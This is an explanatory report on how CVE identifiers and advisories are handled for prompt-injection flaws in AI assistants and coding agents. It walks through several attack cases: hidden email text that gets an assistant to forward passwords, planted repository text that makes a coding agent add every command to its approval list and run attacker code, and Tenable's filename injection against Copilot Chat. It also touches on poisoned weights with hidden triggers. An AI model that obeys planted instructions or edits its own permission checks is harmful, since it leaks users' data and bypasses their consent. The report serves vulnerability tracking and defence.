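# CVE assignment and security advisories for injection flaws in AI products

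## How vulnerabilities are tracked, and what an injection flaw is

A CVE identifier is a public number that names one software vulnerability, so that the vendor, the person who found the flaw and the companies running the software know they are referring to the same one. For example, CVE-2025-32711 names a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that works across a company's email and documents. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a programme that began in 1999. The MITRE Corporation, an American nonprofit, runs it with funding from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Each published number has a structured public record that describes the flaw, lists the affected products, identifies the type of error and links to further information.

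The CVE catalogue is growing fast. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) reported more than 67,000 CVEs by 18 September and a forecast of 96,000 for the year. On 18 November, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the count had already passed 100,000. *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) attributes much of the surge to AI-assisted research, which finds bugs faster. AI products also have flaws of their own. One kind, the injection flaw, is hard to fit into the CVE system because the system was developed for software that behaves quite differently from a language model.

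### Indirect prompt injection

Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant to summarise the morning's email. One message, from a stranger, looks like a routine sales pitch. Below the signature, in white text on a white background, the sender has added an instruction to find the latest message containing a password and forward it to a given address. The employee doesn't see the instruction, but the assistant's software passes the whole message to the language model, including the hidden text. If the assistant has permission to send mail, it may forward the password.

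Indirect prompt injection is an attack in which instructions hidden in content that an AI system reads make it act for the attacker. The attacker needs no access to the system, only a way to put text where the system will read it. In direct injection, the attacker types the instruction into the chat box. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, in its guidance, singles out assistants that can reach email, files, calendars or business systems, because an injection there can expose data or trigger unauthorised actions.

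A language model is vulnerable to injection because it takes in the developer's instructions, the employee's request and the stranger's email as one run of text. It then repeatedly predicts the next token, meaning a word or a piece of a word. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that inside the model there is no "data" and no "instructions", only the next token.

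The title refers to SQL injection, an older and similar attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, and a badly written site passes them to its database as part of a query. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so that the database can never run the input as a command. A language model's prompt has no such separation between instructions and untrusted text. Developers can train a model to give their own instructions priority, mark the untrusted passages, or scan for suspicious phrases, and some of these measures make attacks harder. Scanning is the weakest, since an attacker can reword the same order endlessly. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection. This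 is a judgement about current designs, not a proof, but it follows directly from the lack of any boundary inside the prompt.

David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. The advice that follows is to limit what the model can do. While an assistant is reading mail from strangers, it should have no more power than a company would give those strangers. This matters for vulnerability tracking because it determines what a vendor can repair. The vendor can close one route from planted text to real damage by removing a permission or blocking a channel through which data leaks, but the model will still tend to act on planted text.

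### From report to fix: an ordinary bug

The CVE system is easiest to understand through an ordinary bug. For example, a researcher might find that when version 4.2 of a PDF reader opens a malformed file, it runs whatever code the file's author hid inside.

The researcher reports this to the vendor. Many vendors are CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), organisations authorised to assign CVE identifiers within a stated scope, often their own products. In May 2026 ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, counted 510 CNAs from 42 countries. Research groups, bug bounty companies and national response teams can also be CNAs. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the CNA whose scope best fits the product the first opportunity to assign an identifier, and set out which flaws qualify for one.

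If the vendor accepts the report, it reserves an identifier and must tell the researcher the number. A reserved identifier is a placeholder that both sides can use in their correspondence, but the details of the flaw stay private while the vendor works on a fix.

The programme has CNAs of last resort for cases where the vendor is not a CNA or a CNA refuses to assign a CVE ID. Most finders outside industrial control systems will deal with the one run by MITRE. MITRE prefers that the vendor make the request, but accepts one from the finder if the vendor is unwilling or cannot be reached. The finder must identify what the flaw affects, categorise it, and state a good-faith belief that it is valid and new. MITRE can also assign an ID after another CNA has declined to, once there has been a valid dispute about the refusal.

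Ruling on such disputes is part of the job of a Root, an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs. The CNAs themselves assign CVE numbers and publish records. Google and Red Hat are Roots, and ENISA became one in November 2025. ENISA recruits, trains and manages CNAs in Europe, and had 20 under it by August 2026. Two Top-Level Roots, CISA and MITRE, oversee the Roots and answer to the programme's board. ENISA hopes to become a Top-Level Root "in 2026 or early 2027", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Cybersecurity Agency ENISA Seeks Top-Tier Status in CVE Program* (2026).

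The PDF reader's vendor finishes its repair and releases version 4.3. On the same day it posts a security advisory, its own public notice about the flaw, which names the identifier and urges customers to update. The vendor then publishes the CVE record. The CVE Program recommends doing so within 24 hours of making the identifier public and requires it within 72 hours. The record must include at least one product marked as affected or possibly affected, the flaw's type or cause, a description in English, and a link to a public source other than the record itself. It should also name the fixed versions, but a severity score is not required.

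### What others add to the record

The record now flows into the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs. It usually arrives within an hour. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* describes what staff there may then add, working only from public material:

- a type of flaw from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of the kinds of error that cause vulnerabilities;
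- a severity from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), if the record lacks one;
- a machine-readable statement of which products and versions are vulnerable, in a naming scheme called Common Platform Enumeration (CPE).

NIST calls this enrichment, and until the spring of 2026 it aimed to do it for every record, but it could not keep up. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and although staff enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, a backlog from 2024 never cleared. On 15 April 2026 NIST (2026) stopped trying to enrich every record. It now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, software that the federal government uses, and a defined class of critical software. Other records still appear in the database, but NIST's *Vulnerability Status* includes a "Not Scheduled" label for records outside the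 queue, which they may keep indefinitely unless somebody asks for a review. NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score where the CNA has supplied one, so for many products the only score on file is the one the vendor chose.

In 2024, CISA began attaching decision data to new CVE records under a method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which it developed with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, as SecurityWeek reported. SSVC replaces the single number with a few questions whose answers point to an action. They ask whether anyone has exploited the flaw, whether an attacker can reliably automate the attack from finding targets through to breaking in, and whether success brings partial or total control. CISA puts its answers in a separate part of the record, and heise online's *CVEs* notes that the agency can make additions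 only there, which leaves the vendor's own text unchanged.

On 10 June 2026 CISA issued a directive, BOD 26-04, that sets patching deadlines for federal agencies based on four factors: whether the flaw is on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, whether the affected machine is open to the public internet, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control it gives them. One reason CISA gave was that AI may shorten the time between the release of a patch and the first attacks. The table in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* shows how the factors combine. If the PDF reader is on an office laptop that is not open to the public internet, and the exploit gives total control but cannot be automated, the agency may wait for the next scheduled upgrade. If CISA then adds the flaw to its list, the agency has 14 days to patch it. If the machine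 were also publicly exposed, the agency would have three days and would also have to check for a break-in. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that clears cloud services for federal use, made its own matching rules mandatory by 7 December 2026.

In the last step, a scanner at the customer's company compares its inventory of installed software with the product data in the databases. It finds version 4.2 of the PDF reader on 300 laptops and raises an alert with the CVE identifier. An administrator installs version 4.3, and the case closes when the next scan no longer finds version 4.2.

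### Where an AI assistant breaks the pattern

All of this works because the PDF reader is installed software. Each laptop has its own copy, which carries a version number and stays vulnerable until someone replaces it. A hosted service runs only on the vendor's servers, and customers use it through a browser or an app. They neither install nor patch it, so the vendor's server-side fix protects everyone at once. The CVE Program has a tag for such services, "exclusively-hosted-service". A CNA must add it to a record when every known product in the record exists only in hosted form, and must not add it if the flaw also affects a product on customers' premises.

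Many AI assistants are hosted services, so the scanner has no installed copy to inspect and the administrator has no patch to install. With coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot and Cursor, the programmer installs an editor or extension that has a version number, but the model that reads the code typically runs on someone else's servers.

The chain also assumes that a product has definite versions. An AI assistant combines a model, a mode of operation and a route of access, and the same model may be used in several companies' products. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Developers said that to repair a flaw they need to know the model, its version, the access channel and even the user's location, yet most of the systems collect only the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box. AI researchers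 who found a flaw affecting several developers often did not know where to report it, and few had heard of coordinating bodies such as MITRE and CISA.

With the PDF reader, the vendor's engineers could open the researcher's file and watch the program fail every time. A language model commonly picks each token partly at random, so the same poisoned email may work one day and fail the next with nothing changed, and a failed attack in testing does not show that the flaw is gone. SSVC makes some allowance for chance, since CERT/CC's definition of partial impact includes exploits that offer only a low random chance of total control.

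A root cause in code is the hardest detail to supply. The PDF reader's vendor could find the faulty function, correct it, and name the error in the record. With the poisoned email, every component may have run as its programmers intended: the mail program delivered the message, the assistant passed it to the model, and the model predicted the next token. The record must still specify a type or cause. Since August 2026, the rules have let a CNA that cannot determine one leave it open temporarily, but the CNA must fill it in once it has enough information. The vendor will probably find the cause in the parts around the model, such as a permission to forward mail without asking the user. Removing that permission fixes this example, but the next planted email can still steer the model towards its remaining tools.

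## Deciding whether an injection flaw gets a CVE identifier

Before a CNA can record the cause of an injection flaw, it has to decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability under version 4.2.0 of the CVE Program's rules, in force since 25 August 2026. Those rules mention artificial intelligence only once, in rule 4.2.3, which bars a CNA from basing an assignment decision solely on the type of technology. A vendor therefore can't refuse an identifier merely because the product is an AI model. For everything else, the CNA has to apply rules that the programme wrote for software in general.

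### The test for a vulnerability

The programme's definition of a vulnerability has two parts. The first is a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality (who can read the data), integrity (whether data and behaviour stay as they should be) or availability (whether the system works when people need it). The second is broader and covers any conditions or behaviour that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Injection flaws fit the second part better. In the example of the poisoned email, no component malfunctioned, but forwarding the company's passwords to a stranger clearly violated an implicit policy.

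Five rules do most of the work in applying this definition to injection:

- Under rule 4.1.2, behaviour with no security impact should not count. An attacker gaining access is an impact, and so is a system becoming less available.
- Under rule 4.1.3, insecure default settings should count, with exceptions for defaults that are well documented and widely known.
- Under rule 4.1.6, getting past a detection technique that is inherently imperfect should not count, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation contains a specific vulnerability. The programme reworded this rule in version 4.2.0 to make its meaning clearer.
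- Under rule 4.1.9, a CNA deciding whether a report contains one vulnerability or several should consider whether the vendor could fix each part independently.
- Under rule 4.4.3, a CNA that still can't decide after a good-faith effort should assign an identifier.

All five of these rules are recommendations, because they use "should", which in the programme's usage marks a recommendation, rather than "must", which marks an obligation. Two CNAs can therefore reach opposite answers about the same report and both stay within the rules.

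### Three invented cases

Suppose a shop's chatbot has instructions to stay formal and never joke, but a customer draws it into a long role-play and it starts answering in rude limericks. This may embarrass the shop, but the customer has gained no access to anything and the service still works. The instruction about tone isn't a security policy, so under rule 4.1.2 the shop's supplier has no vulnerability that needs a CVE identifier. If the same role-play made the chatbot reveal another customer's address, the flaw would qualify for one, because the CNA judges the effect of the manipulation rather than its cleverness.

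Suppose an email assistant passes each incoming message through a classifier, a small model trained to recognise injected instructions. A researcher rewords a malicious message until the classifier lets it through, and the assistant then only summarises the message. This is close to a textbook case for rule 4.1.6, since no classifier catches every rewording. An exception would apply if the researcher found that the classifier read only the first 2,000 characters of a message, because that is a specific defect in one implementation that the vendor can repair.

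The other exception, for techniques that are "fundamentally ineffective", is harder to apply. A critic could say it covers every injection classifier, because attackers can easily reword their messages. A vendor could answer that a filter that stops nine attacks in ten is still worth having. The rules set no threshold for effectiveness. If the message had made the assistant forward a password, the vendor would have a vulnerability to record, but that vulnerability would most naturally be the assistant's freedom to send mail rather than the classifier's failure to catch the message.

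Rule 4.4.3 could apply in a variation on this case, where the message gets past the classifier and makes the assistant's summary give the wrong bank account number for an invoice. The attacker has gained no access, and the employee could still open the original email. But the attacker has falsified the summary, which looks like harm to integrity. A CNA that can't settle this should assign an identifier, so that people at least have a common name for the problem.

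The clearest case is a coding agent that can change its own permissions. By default, the agent asks the programmer before running any command that isn't on a list in a settings file. But it can edit project files, including the settings file, without asking. An attacker plants text in a code repository instructing the agent to add every command to the list and then run the attacker's program. When the agent does so, the attacker can run code, and the product has broken its explicit policy of asking first. The 2025 records for GitHub Copilot and Cursor concern flaws of this kind.

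Under Rule 4.1.3, a CNA should treat a default setting as a vulnerability if it allows direct exploitation or leads to security behaviour that would surprise users. It should not if an authorised user has knowingly changed the default in a well-documented way, for instance by switching approval off.

Two records with opposite outcomes both involve non-interactive mode, in which an agent runs without asking anyone for approval. According to Vulners, a vulnerability database, the CNA later rejected CVE-2026-35022, an identifier for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The CNA judged the behaviour to be intended because the program's help text already explicitly warned people to use the mode only in directories they trust. The other record concerns Strands Agents Tools, Amazon's set of components for building agents. According to GCVE, another public database, a crafted prompt could switch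 on non-interactive mode for a tool that runs Python code, and so skip the step at which a person gives consent. Amazon, acting as the CNA, assigned an identifier and fixed the flaw in version 0.8.5. An attacker could therefore use a prompt to switch on the risky mode in Strands, while Claude Code users chose it themselves after a warning.

The CNA also has to decide how many identifiers to assign. In the settings-file case, the model obeys planted text, the agent edits the file without approval, and the attacker's program runs. None of these does the damage alone, and under rule 4.1.10 a CNA should treat interdependent conditions as one vulnerability. If the same agent could also leak data by loading an image from the attacker's server, that flaw should get its own identifier, because fixing either flaw would leave the other in place. If a single permission change would stop a hundred rewordings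 of the planted text, they all share one identifier. The number of CVEs for an AI product is therefore closer to the number of repairs its vendor can make than to the number of attacks that work on it.

### Does the flaw belong to the model or to the application?

In the settings-file case, the CNA finds the fault in the software around the model. NVIDIA's September 2025 post *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that this is almost always the right place to look. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, which other software loads and runs. NVIDIA sorts most proposals for model CVEs into three groups. Some describe bugs in the software that loads or serves the model. Others describe tampering with the weights or the training data, which NVIDIA would handle by checking where the weights and data came from. The rest describe statistical behaviour that models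 have in common, such as memorising parts of their training data or misreading inputs crafted to fool them.

NVIDIA then proposes two questions. Has the model failed at its intended job of turning inputs into outputs, in a way that violates a security property? And is the problem specific enough to this model that an identifier would help users find and repair it? NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is almost always no. Its one exception is deliberate poisoning, in which an attacker adds malicious examples to the training data and leaves a hidden trigger in a particular set of weights. An administrator can search for those weights and replace them, so a CVE might help.

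For prompt injection, NVIDIA's second question is more persuasive. A CVE record for a model that follows instructions in the text it reads would apply equally to competing models and give administrators nothing to install. NVIDIA also compares prompt injection to SQL injection, where it blames the application and not the database. This argument is weaker because language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query. The comparison does hold after the model has followed an injected instruction, because the application can still refuse to send the email or run the command.

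The CVE AI Working Group has taken a similar view. The group formed in August 2024, according to *No CVE, No Problem*, a post by the security company Zafran. On 1 October 2025 it presented a draft playbook for organisations that release AI products to the CVE Board, which governs the programme (CVE Board, 2025). The draft was meant to clarify when flaws in AI systems should get CVE identifiers. It covered prompt injection and deserialization bugs, in which loading a model file runs code hidden inside it. The group emphasised that most problems arise in applications rather than in the models themselves. Attendees wanted precise guidance on telling a vulnerability from a weakness or an exploit, and discussed whether to publish a white paper or a blog post.

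No final version appears to have come out by December 2026, so CNAs are still deciding injection cases without a published guide written for such cases. The CVE Program (2026) held an online forum on AI and vulnerabilities on 30 July, with more than 700 people registered, but it was about AI that finds bugs, and the organisers said they had no predetermined policy to announce.

The best opposing case comes from *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2020), published before ChatGPT, in which Spring, Galyardt and colleagues asked what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers. They worked at the institute that houses CERT/CC, itself a CNA, and tested the idea on one of CERT/CC's own notes. The note warned that an attacker can craft inputs that make a classifier trained by gradient descent give whatever answer the attacker wants. Gradient descent is the standard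 training procedure, in which a computer adjusts a model's weights step by step to reduce its errors.

Spring and colleagues checked the note against the CNA rules of the time and concluded that it qualified for a CVE identifier under a literal reading. A CNA had to accept an issue that violated a product's security policy. The researchers reasoned that an acceptable error rate could serve as such a policy, and that an attacker who can cause errors at will violates it. Products that used a shared technology insecurely each needed their own identifier, unless there was no secure way to use it, in which case one identifier covered them all. Nobody knew a secure way to train a model with gradient descent, so the flaw needed a single identifier. It also met the only remaining criteria, since it was public and within CERT/CC's scope.

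They also had a precedent in CVE-2004-2761, which identifies a weakness in the MD5 cryptographic algorithm rather than in any one product that uses it. The current rules still cite it as an example of a method that became insecure as computers grew faster.

Several of the authors and CERT/CC's analysts were unconvinced. No vendor owns gradient descent, so nobody is responsible for repairing it. Some models never receive input from an attacker. Many organisations also require staff to fix every flaw with a CVE within a set time, but the only known remedy here was to add layers of defence around the model. Many of the analysts found it easier to think of the problem as a type of weakness, which belongs in the CWE catalogue. The paper makes no firm recommendation and leaves open whether the rules or the analysts' intuitions should change.

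Spring and colleagues also considered trained models, which look more like products because they have versions and can stay in use for years. Their example was a printed T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from two widely used person detectors. A CVE record for those detectors could include specific advice, such as switching to infrared cameras. But every trained model of the time was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, so every release would have come with an open CVE.

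They did find one possible real case, CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in Apple's face-recognition lock, Face ID. Apple fixed it by improving the machine-learning models. This counts against the strongest reading of NVIDIA's position, since the repair was in the model and the identifier still served its purpose. But Face ID has an obvious security policy, that only the owner's face unlocks the phone, and customers had an update to install. A general-purpose language model that follows planted text usually has no obvious security policy and no update for customers to install.

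Rule 4.2.14 of the current rules keeps the same distinction for shared technology, so the number of identifiers for prompt injection depends on whether there is a secure way to build on a language model. If there is no secure way, a CNA would have to assign one identifier to prompt injection itself, and every assistant would share it. If there is a secure way, for instance by limiting the model's permissions to those the author of the text it is reading should have, then each application that fails to use it needs its own identifier. The CVEs for Copilot, Cursor and Strands fit the second reading. That reading is also more useful, because a single shared identifier would stay open indefinitely and apply to every AI product a company owns.

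This leaves some problems without a name. Zafran argues that when each researcher describes a data-poisoning route differently, defenders find it harder to write detections and set repair deadlines. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* also calls for bringing new AI vulnerability standards into the CVE Program. Both companies sell security products, but the complaint is reasonable. A CWE entry can partly address it by giving a type of flaw a common name without implying that a patch exists.

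### Who decides

The product's vendor usually gets the first opportunity to assign an identifier, which the rules call the right of first refusal. When the open-source project curl (2024), which makes a common tool for transferring data, became a CNA, it explained that nobody else could now register CVEs for its products without involving the project. If the project refused to assign one, someone could still get it through an appeals process.

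A supplier's decision about its own product also carries more weight when it confirms a vulnerability than when it denies one. Under rule 4.1.1, other CNAs should agree if the supplier concludes there is a vulnerability, but the rules contain no matching recommendation if it concludes there is none.

The process after a refusal depends on whether the flaw is already public. If it is, the vendor loses the first chance to assign an identifier when it has stated in advance that it won't assign one, replies within 72 hours that it won't, or doesn't reply within 72 hours. A Root must then decide for itself whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it decides that it is, the Root must direct a CNA of last resort or another suitable CNA to assign an identifier as quickly as possible, and within 72 hours of learning about the refusal.

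If the flaw is still private, the finder's options depend on why the vendor refused. If the vendor accepts that the flaw is real but chooses not to assign an identifier, a finder that is itself a CNA with a suitable scope may assign it, and any finder may ask a CNA of last resort to do so. Version 4.2.0 made clear that this doesn't require a dispute. If the vendor denies that there is a vulnerability, the finder has to open a dispute.

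Injection flaws are especially open to that denial because the vendor can often say that the product worked as designed. If the vendor does so, a researcher who kept the flaw private during the vendor's review, as most vendors ask, has to use the dispute process. Publishing the flaw opens the faster route with the 72-hour deadlines, which gives researchers a reason to publish even though the programme wants them to coordinate.

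The two sides in a dispute should first try to settle it themselves and then follow a formal policy, which the programme updated in August 2025, according to CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2025). People can also dispute a record after publication. If the CNA or the programme's secretariat marks the record as contested, it must add a "disputed" tag and an explanation, and programme members who display the record must show both. Some records stay disputed permanently. At the October 2025 meeting, some participants suggested that a group with several perspectives should make a final ruling on these records. Others saw more value in showing both positions and letting each organisation decide according to its own circumstances. The second approach suits the many injection flaws whose danger depends on how people use the product.

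The CVE Board (2026) reviewed one dispute in detail on 7 January. The parties are identified only as CNA1 and CNA2 in the minutes, which do not name the product or the type of flaw, so nothing in them indicates that the dispute involved AI. CNA1, a vendor, had received a researcher's report and did not at first consider the issue a vulnerability. On the researcher's behalf, CNA2 took the case to MITRE, which was acting as Top-Level Root. MITRE opened a joint discussion, found that the two sides disagreed about whether a vulnerability existed, and asked for more time to work with the researcher and the software's open-source maintainer. CNA2 eventually published the CVE record.

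The case also exposed a misunderstanding about the 72-hour expectation for assigning an identifier. The Board's discussion clarified that the 72 hours start only once someone has determined that a vulnerability exists, not when the report arrives. This is in tension with the rule for public flaws, under which a case can go to a Root if the vendor does not respond within 72 hours. The programme listed no change to that passage when it revised its rules in August 2026. For a private report of an injection flaw, the hard part is determining whether a vulnerability exists, so under this clarification a vendor can deliberate for months without missing the deadline.

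Disputes are also laborious. Participants at the January meeting complained that the several organisations involved coordinate through email threads, which makes a case's history hard to track. At the July 2026 forum, Daniel Larson of CISA said that CNAs of last resort have to decide cases on incomplete technical information, while the suppliers whose expertise they need are overloaded.

### A refusal: the file name that gave orders

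*Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* (TRA-2025-53), from the security company Tenable, documents a case in which the vendor decided against a CVE identifier. Copilot Chat, an AI assistant in Microsoft's code editor Visual Studio Code, puts the names of the files in the current folder into the model's prompt. Tenable's researchers created a file whose name was an instruction for any AI assistant to open it and follow the instructions inside. Those instructions were to run a setup script, which sent the contents of a file on the computer to an outside website. An attacker could plant the file and the script in a repository and wait for someone to download it. The victim then only had to open the folder and type something to Copilot, even "hello".

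The attack did not always work, and some of the actions needed the user's approval. But Tenable points out that users may approve an agent's requests quickly without understanding them, and that running a setup script is normal in many projects.

Tenable needed four weeks to find somewhere to send the report. It first contacted GitHub, which Microsoft owns, on 9 July 2025. GitHub insisted on reports through HackerOne, a bug bounty platform that Tenable said it could not use. On 6 August Tenable noticed that Copilot Chat had become open source and that its security file pointed to Microsoft's response centre, which opened a case the same day. Microsoft asked for screenshots or a video, but Tenable did not see the request until 4 September and sent a video on 10 September.

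On 3 October Microsoft replied that this was not a security vulnerability. It said the behaviour matched the intended design of Workspace Trust, an editor feature that asks users whether they trust a folder before its contents can run code. On 20 October Tenable told Microsoft that it had reproduced the attack that afternoon, and Microsoft passed the information to its engineers. In its advisory, Tenable rates the flaw as medium severity and says that no fix will come.

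Microsoft's refusal is defensible under the current rules. The user has made a documented choice to trust the folder, and then approves at least some of the actions. The case against it is that people who trust a folder are probably thinking about the code in it, and would be surprised that their assistant can take instructions from a file's name. Surprising security behaviour is one ground on which a CNA should find a default setting vulnerable. Rule 4.4.3 would favour an identifier if the vendor were unsure, but it does not apply when a vendor is confident that nothing is wrong. Tenable's timeline shows no formal dispute.

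The 2026 rules might have shortened the first four weeks. Under the new rule 3.2.4.2, a CNA must offer a way to request an identifier without accepting terms that restrict CVE assignment or publication, or it gives up its right of first refusal. Tenable did not explain why it couldn't use HackerOne, so the rule may not have applied.

### Which AI vendors assign their own identifiers

Microsoft, GitHub, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic are all CNAs, so each gets the first decision on flaws in its own products. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) counted more than 530 CNAs in August 2026 and reported that GitHub alone had already published over 7,000 identifiers that year. Some companies that look for flaws in AI products are also CNAs, including HiddenLayer (2023), which sells security for AI models and became a CNA in December 2023.

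Under the policy it set out on 20 November, OpenAI (2025) will generally assign CVE identifiers to flaws in software it distributes, if outsiders report them and they are both exploitable and important. It generally won't do so for flaws on its own servers. The policy also excludes jailbreaks (prompts that talk a model out of its safeguards), hallucinations and other problems with a model's behaviour or content, which people can report through separate channels. It doesn't mention prompt injection by name. An injection that made OpenAI's installed software run an attacker's commands would seem to qualify, while one that only changed what the model wrote would not.

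OpenAI won't assign identifiers for "misconfigurations". This exclusion is consistent with the CVE programme's recommendation in rule 4.1.3 if it covers only mistakes by customers, but conflicts with it if it also covers insecure settings that OpenAI ships as the default.

Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026. According to *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026), its scope covers software, services and open-source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes. Anthropic may therefore assign CVE identifiers to flaws in its services, but the scope does not determine which flaws will receive one. Its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations and directs them to a separate address. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks with partner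 organisations, which suggests that these problems are getting their own system outside the CVE Program.

The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, which runs for an initial six months, also lets OpenAI and Anthropic assign identifiers to some flaws that their models find in other people's software. A lab may not assign an identifier if the product's supplier is a CNA, so under the pilot Anthropic can't assign one to an injection flaw in Microsoft's assistant, nor can OpenAI for a flaw in Anthropic's. If the supplier isn't a CNA, the lab must contact it and wait 72 hours, in case the supplier prefers to get the identifier elsewhere.

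### What vendors say they will accept

The large vendors are not typical. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that build AI products, taken from lists by the market research firm Gartner. Of these, 96 (36%) had no public channel for reporting a vulnerability. Another 40% ran bug bounties, which pay for valid reports, and most of the rest accepted reports without paying. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI-related flaws in their policies.

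Piao and colleagues then counted how often those policies placed each type of problem in or out of scope:

| Type of problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Bypassing authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model (extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

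The pattern resembles the CVE rules. When policies define a flaw by the security harm it does, they place it in scope 91% of the time, and none of them excluded unauthorised access to data or bypassed authorisation. Policies include a problem less often the more it concerns only what the model writes. Prompt injection lies in between, probably because the term names a technique whose result can be anything from a stolen password to rude text.

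The reasons for exclusion also come up in CVE decisions. Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Five objected that nobody could reproduce the problem reliably, four accepted the risk as low, and two said they had no way to patch it. Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely.

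These figures include only 14 mentions of prompt injection and come from published policies, not from how companies handled actual reports. A bug bounty's scope also determines only what a company will accept or pay for. A vendor can pay for a report without ever assigning a CVE, and a flaw outside the bounty's scope can still meet the CVE programme's definition. The 96 companies with no reporting channel are probably a bigger obstacle for finders. Someone who discovers an injection flaw in one of their products has no obvious place to report it and may have to start with a CNA of last resort.

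## Hosted assistants and CVEs that ask nothing of the customer

A vendor can accept that an injection flaw in its hosted assistant is a vulnerability and still see little reason to give it a CVE identifier, because the vendor has usually fixed the flaw before anyone outside could read about it. Cloud companies long reasoned this way about all their services. The CVE Program and Microsoft both moved away from this position in 2024, a year before EchoLeak became the best-known injection flaw in a hosted assistant.

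### From "customers must act" to "significant harm"

Microsoft once told customers of Azure, its cloud platform, that a CVE "indicates that action is needed from customers in order to remain secure". A flaw got a CVE only if Microsoft disclosed it publicly and customers had to do something about it. Azure then sent a message, typically headed "Action Required", to the customers whose resources were vulnerable. This was convenient for administrators, who could tell from CVEs whether they had work to do. But they couldn't assume that a service without CVEs had been safe, because Microsoft might have repaired serious flaws on its own servers.

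The CVE Program's rules changed first. Board members and CNA staff had been rewriting them since mid-2022, and a majority of the CVE Board voted for version 4.0 within a day of the vote on 24 April 2024, according to a CVE Program notice. The published document gives 8 May as the approval date. The rules took effect on 8 August, after a 90-day grace period for CNAs.

Two of the CVE Program's new rules matter most for hosted assistants. Rule 4.2.3, the ban on deciding solely by type of technology, covers cloud services as well as AI, so a vendor can no longer refuse an identifier just because the product runs on its own servers. Under rule 4.2.2.2, a CNA should disclose a vulnerability and assign an identifier if either of two conditions holds:

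- the vulnerability could cause significant harm;
- it requires action or risk assessment by someone other than the CNA or the supplier.

The older practice covered only the patching half of the second condition. Under the new rule, serious potential harm is enough by itself to justify a CVE, even if the vendor has already fixed everything. The second condition now also covers cases where customers have nothing to install but may need to reassess a risk.

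The rule is still a recommendation, and the programme told CNAs that they would continue to decide what "significant harm" means. However, rule 4.2.5 bars a CNA from assigning an identifier to a flaw it doesn't intend to disclose, unless the flaw is already public or someone is expected to publish it, so a cloud vendor can't normally give a researcher an identifier and then keep the flaw private.

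### Microsoft's decision of June 2024

On 27 June 2024, before the rules took effect, Microsoft announced that it would issue CVEs for critical vulnerabilities in its cloud services, even if customers did not need to install a patch or do anything else. In Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency*, Lisa Olson, a senior programme manager, stressed the "or" between the two conditions in rule 4.2.2.2 and urged other CNAs to consider how the new rules affected their products.

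The commitment covers only flaws that Microsoft itself rates "critical", whatever their CVSS score, so Microsoft decides which flaws qualify. In late 2024, for example, it published notices for flaws in Azure, its Partner Network website and Copilot Studio, a tool for building AI assistants. It rated all three critical, but according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Patches Exploited Vulnerability in Partner Network Website*, only the Copilot Studio flaw had a CVSS score in the critical range.

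Olson acknowledged that some customers wouldn't want to spend time on records that require no action, so Microsoft gave them ways to filter these out. It added a column to the Security Update Guide, its public list of vulnerabilities, showing whether customers must act. It also added a new type of note with that information to the API, which other software can use to fetch the same list. Microsoft said it would also put the "exclusively-hosted-service" tag in the CVE record to show that customers didn't need to act. Its first example was CVE-2024-35260.

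The tag is the least reliable of these signals because the CVE Program defines it by where the product runs, not by what customers must do. If a flaw in a hosted service exposed customers' passwords, the record would need the tag, but customers would still have to change their passwords. For a Microsoft product, the customer-action field shows directly whether customers must act.

### EchoLeak

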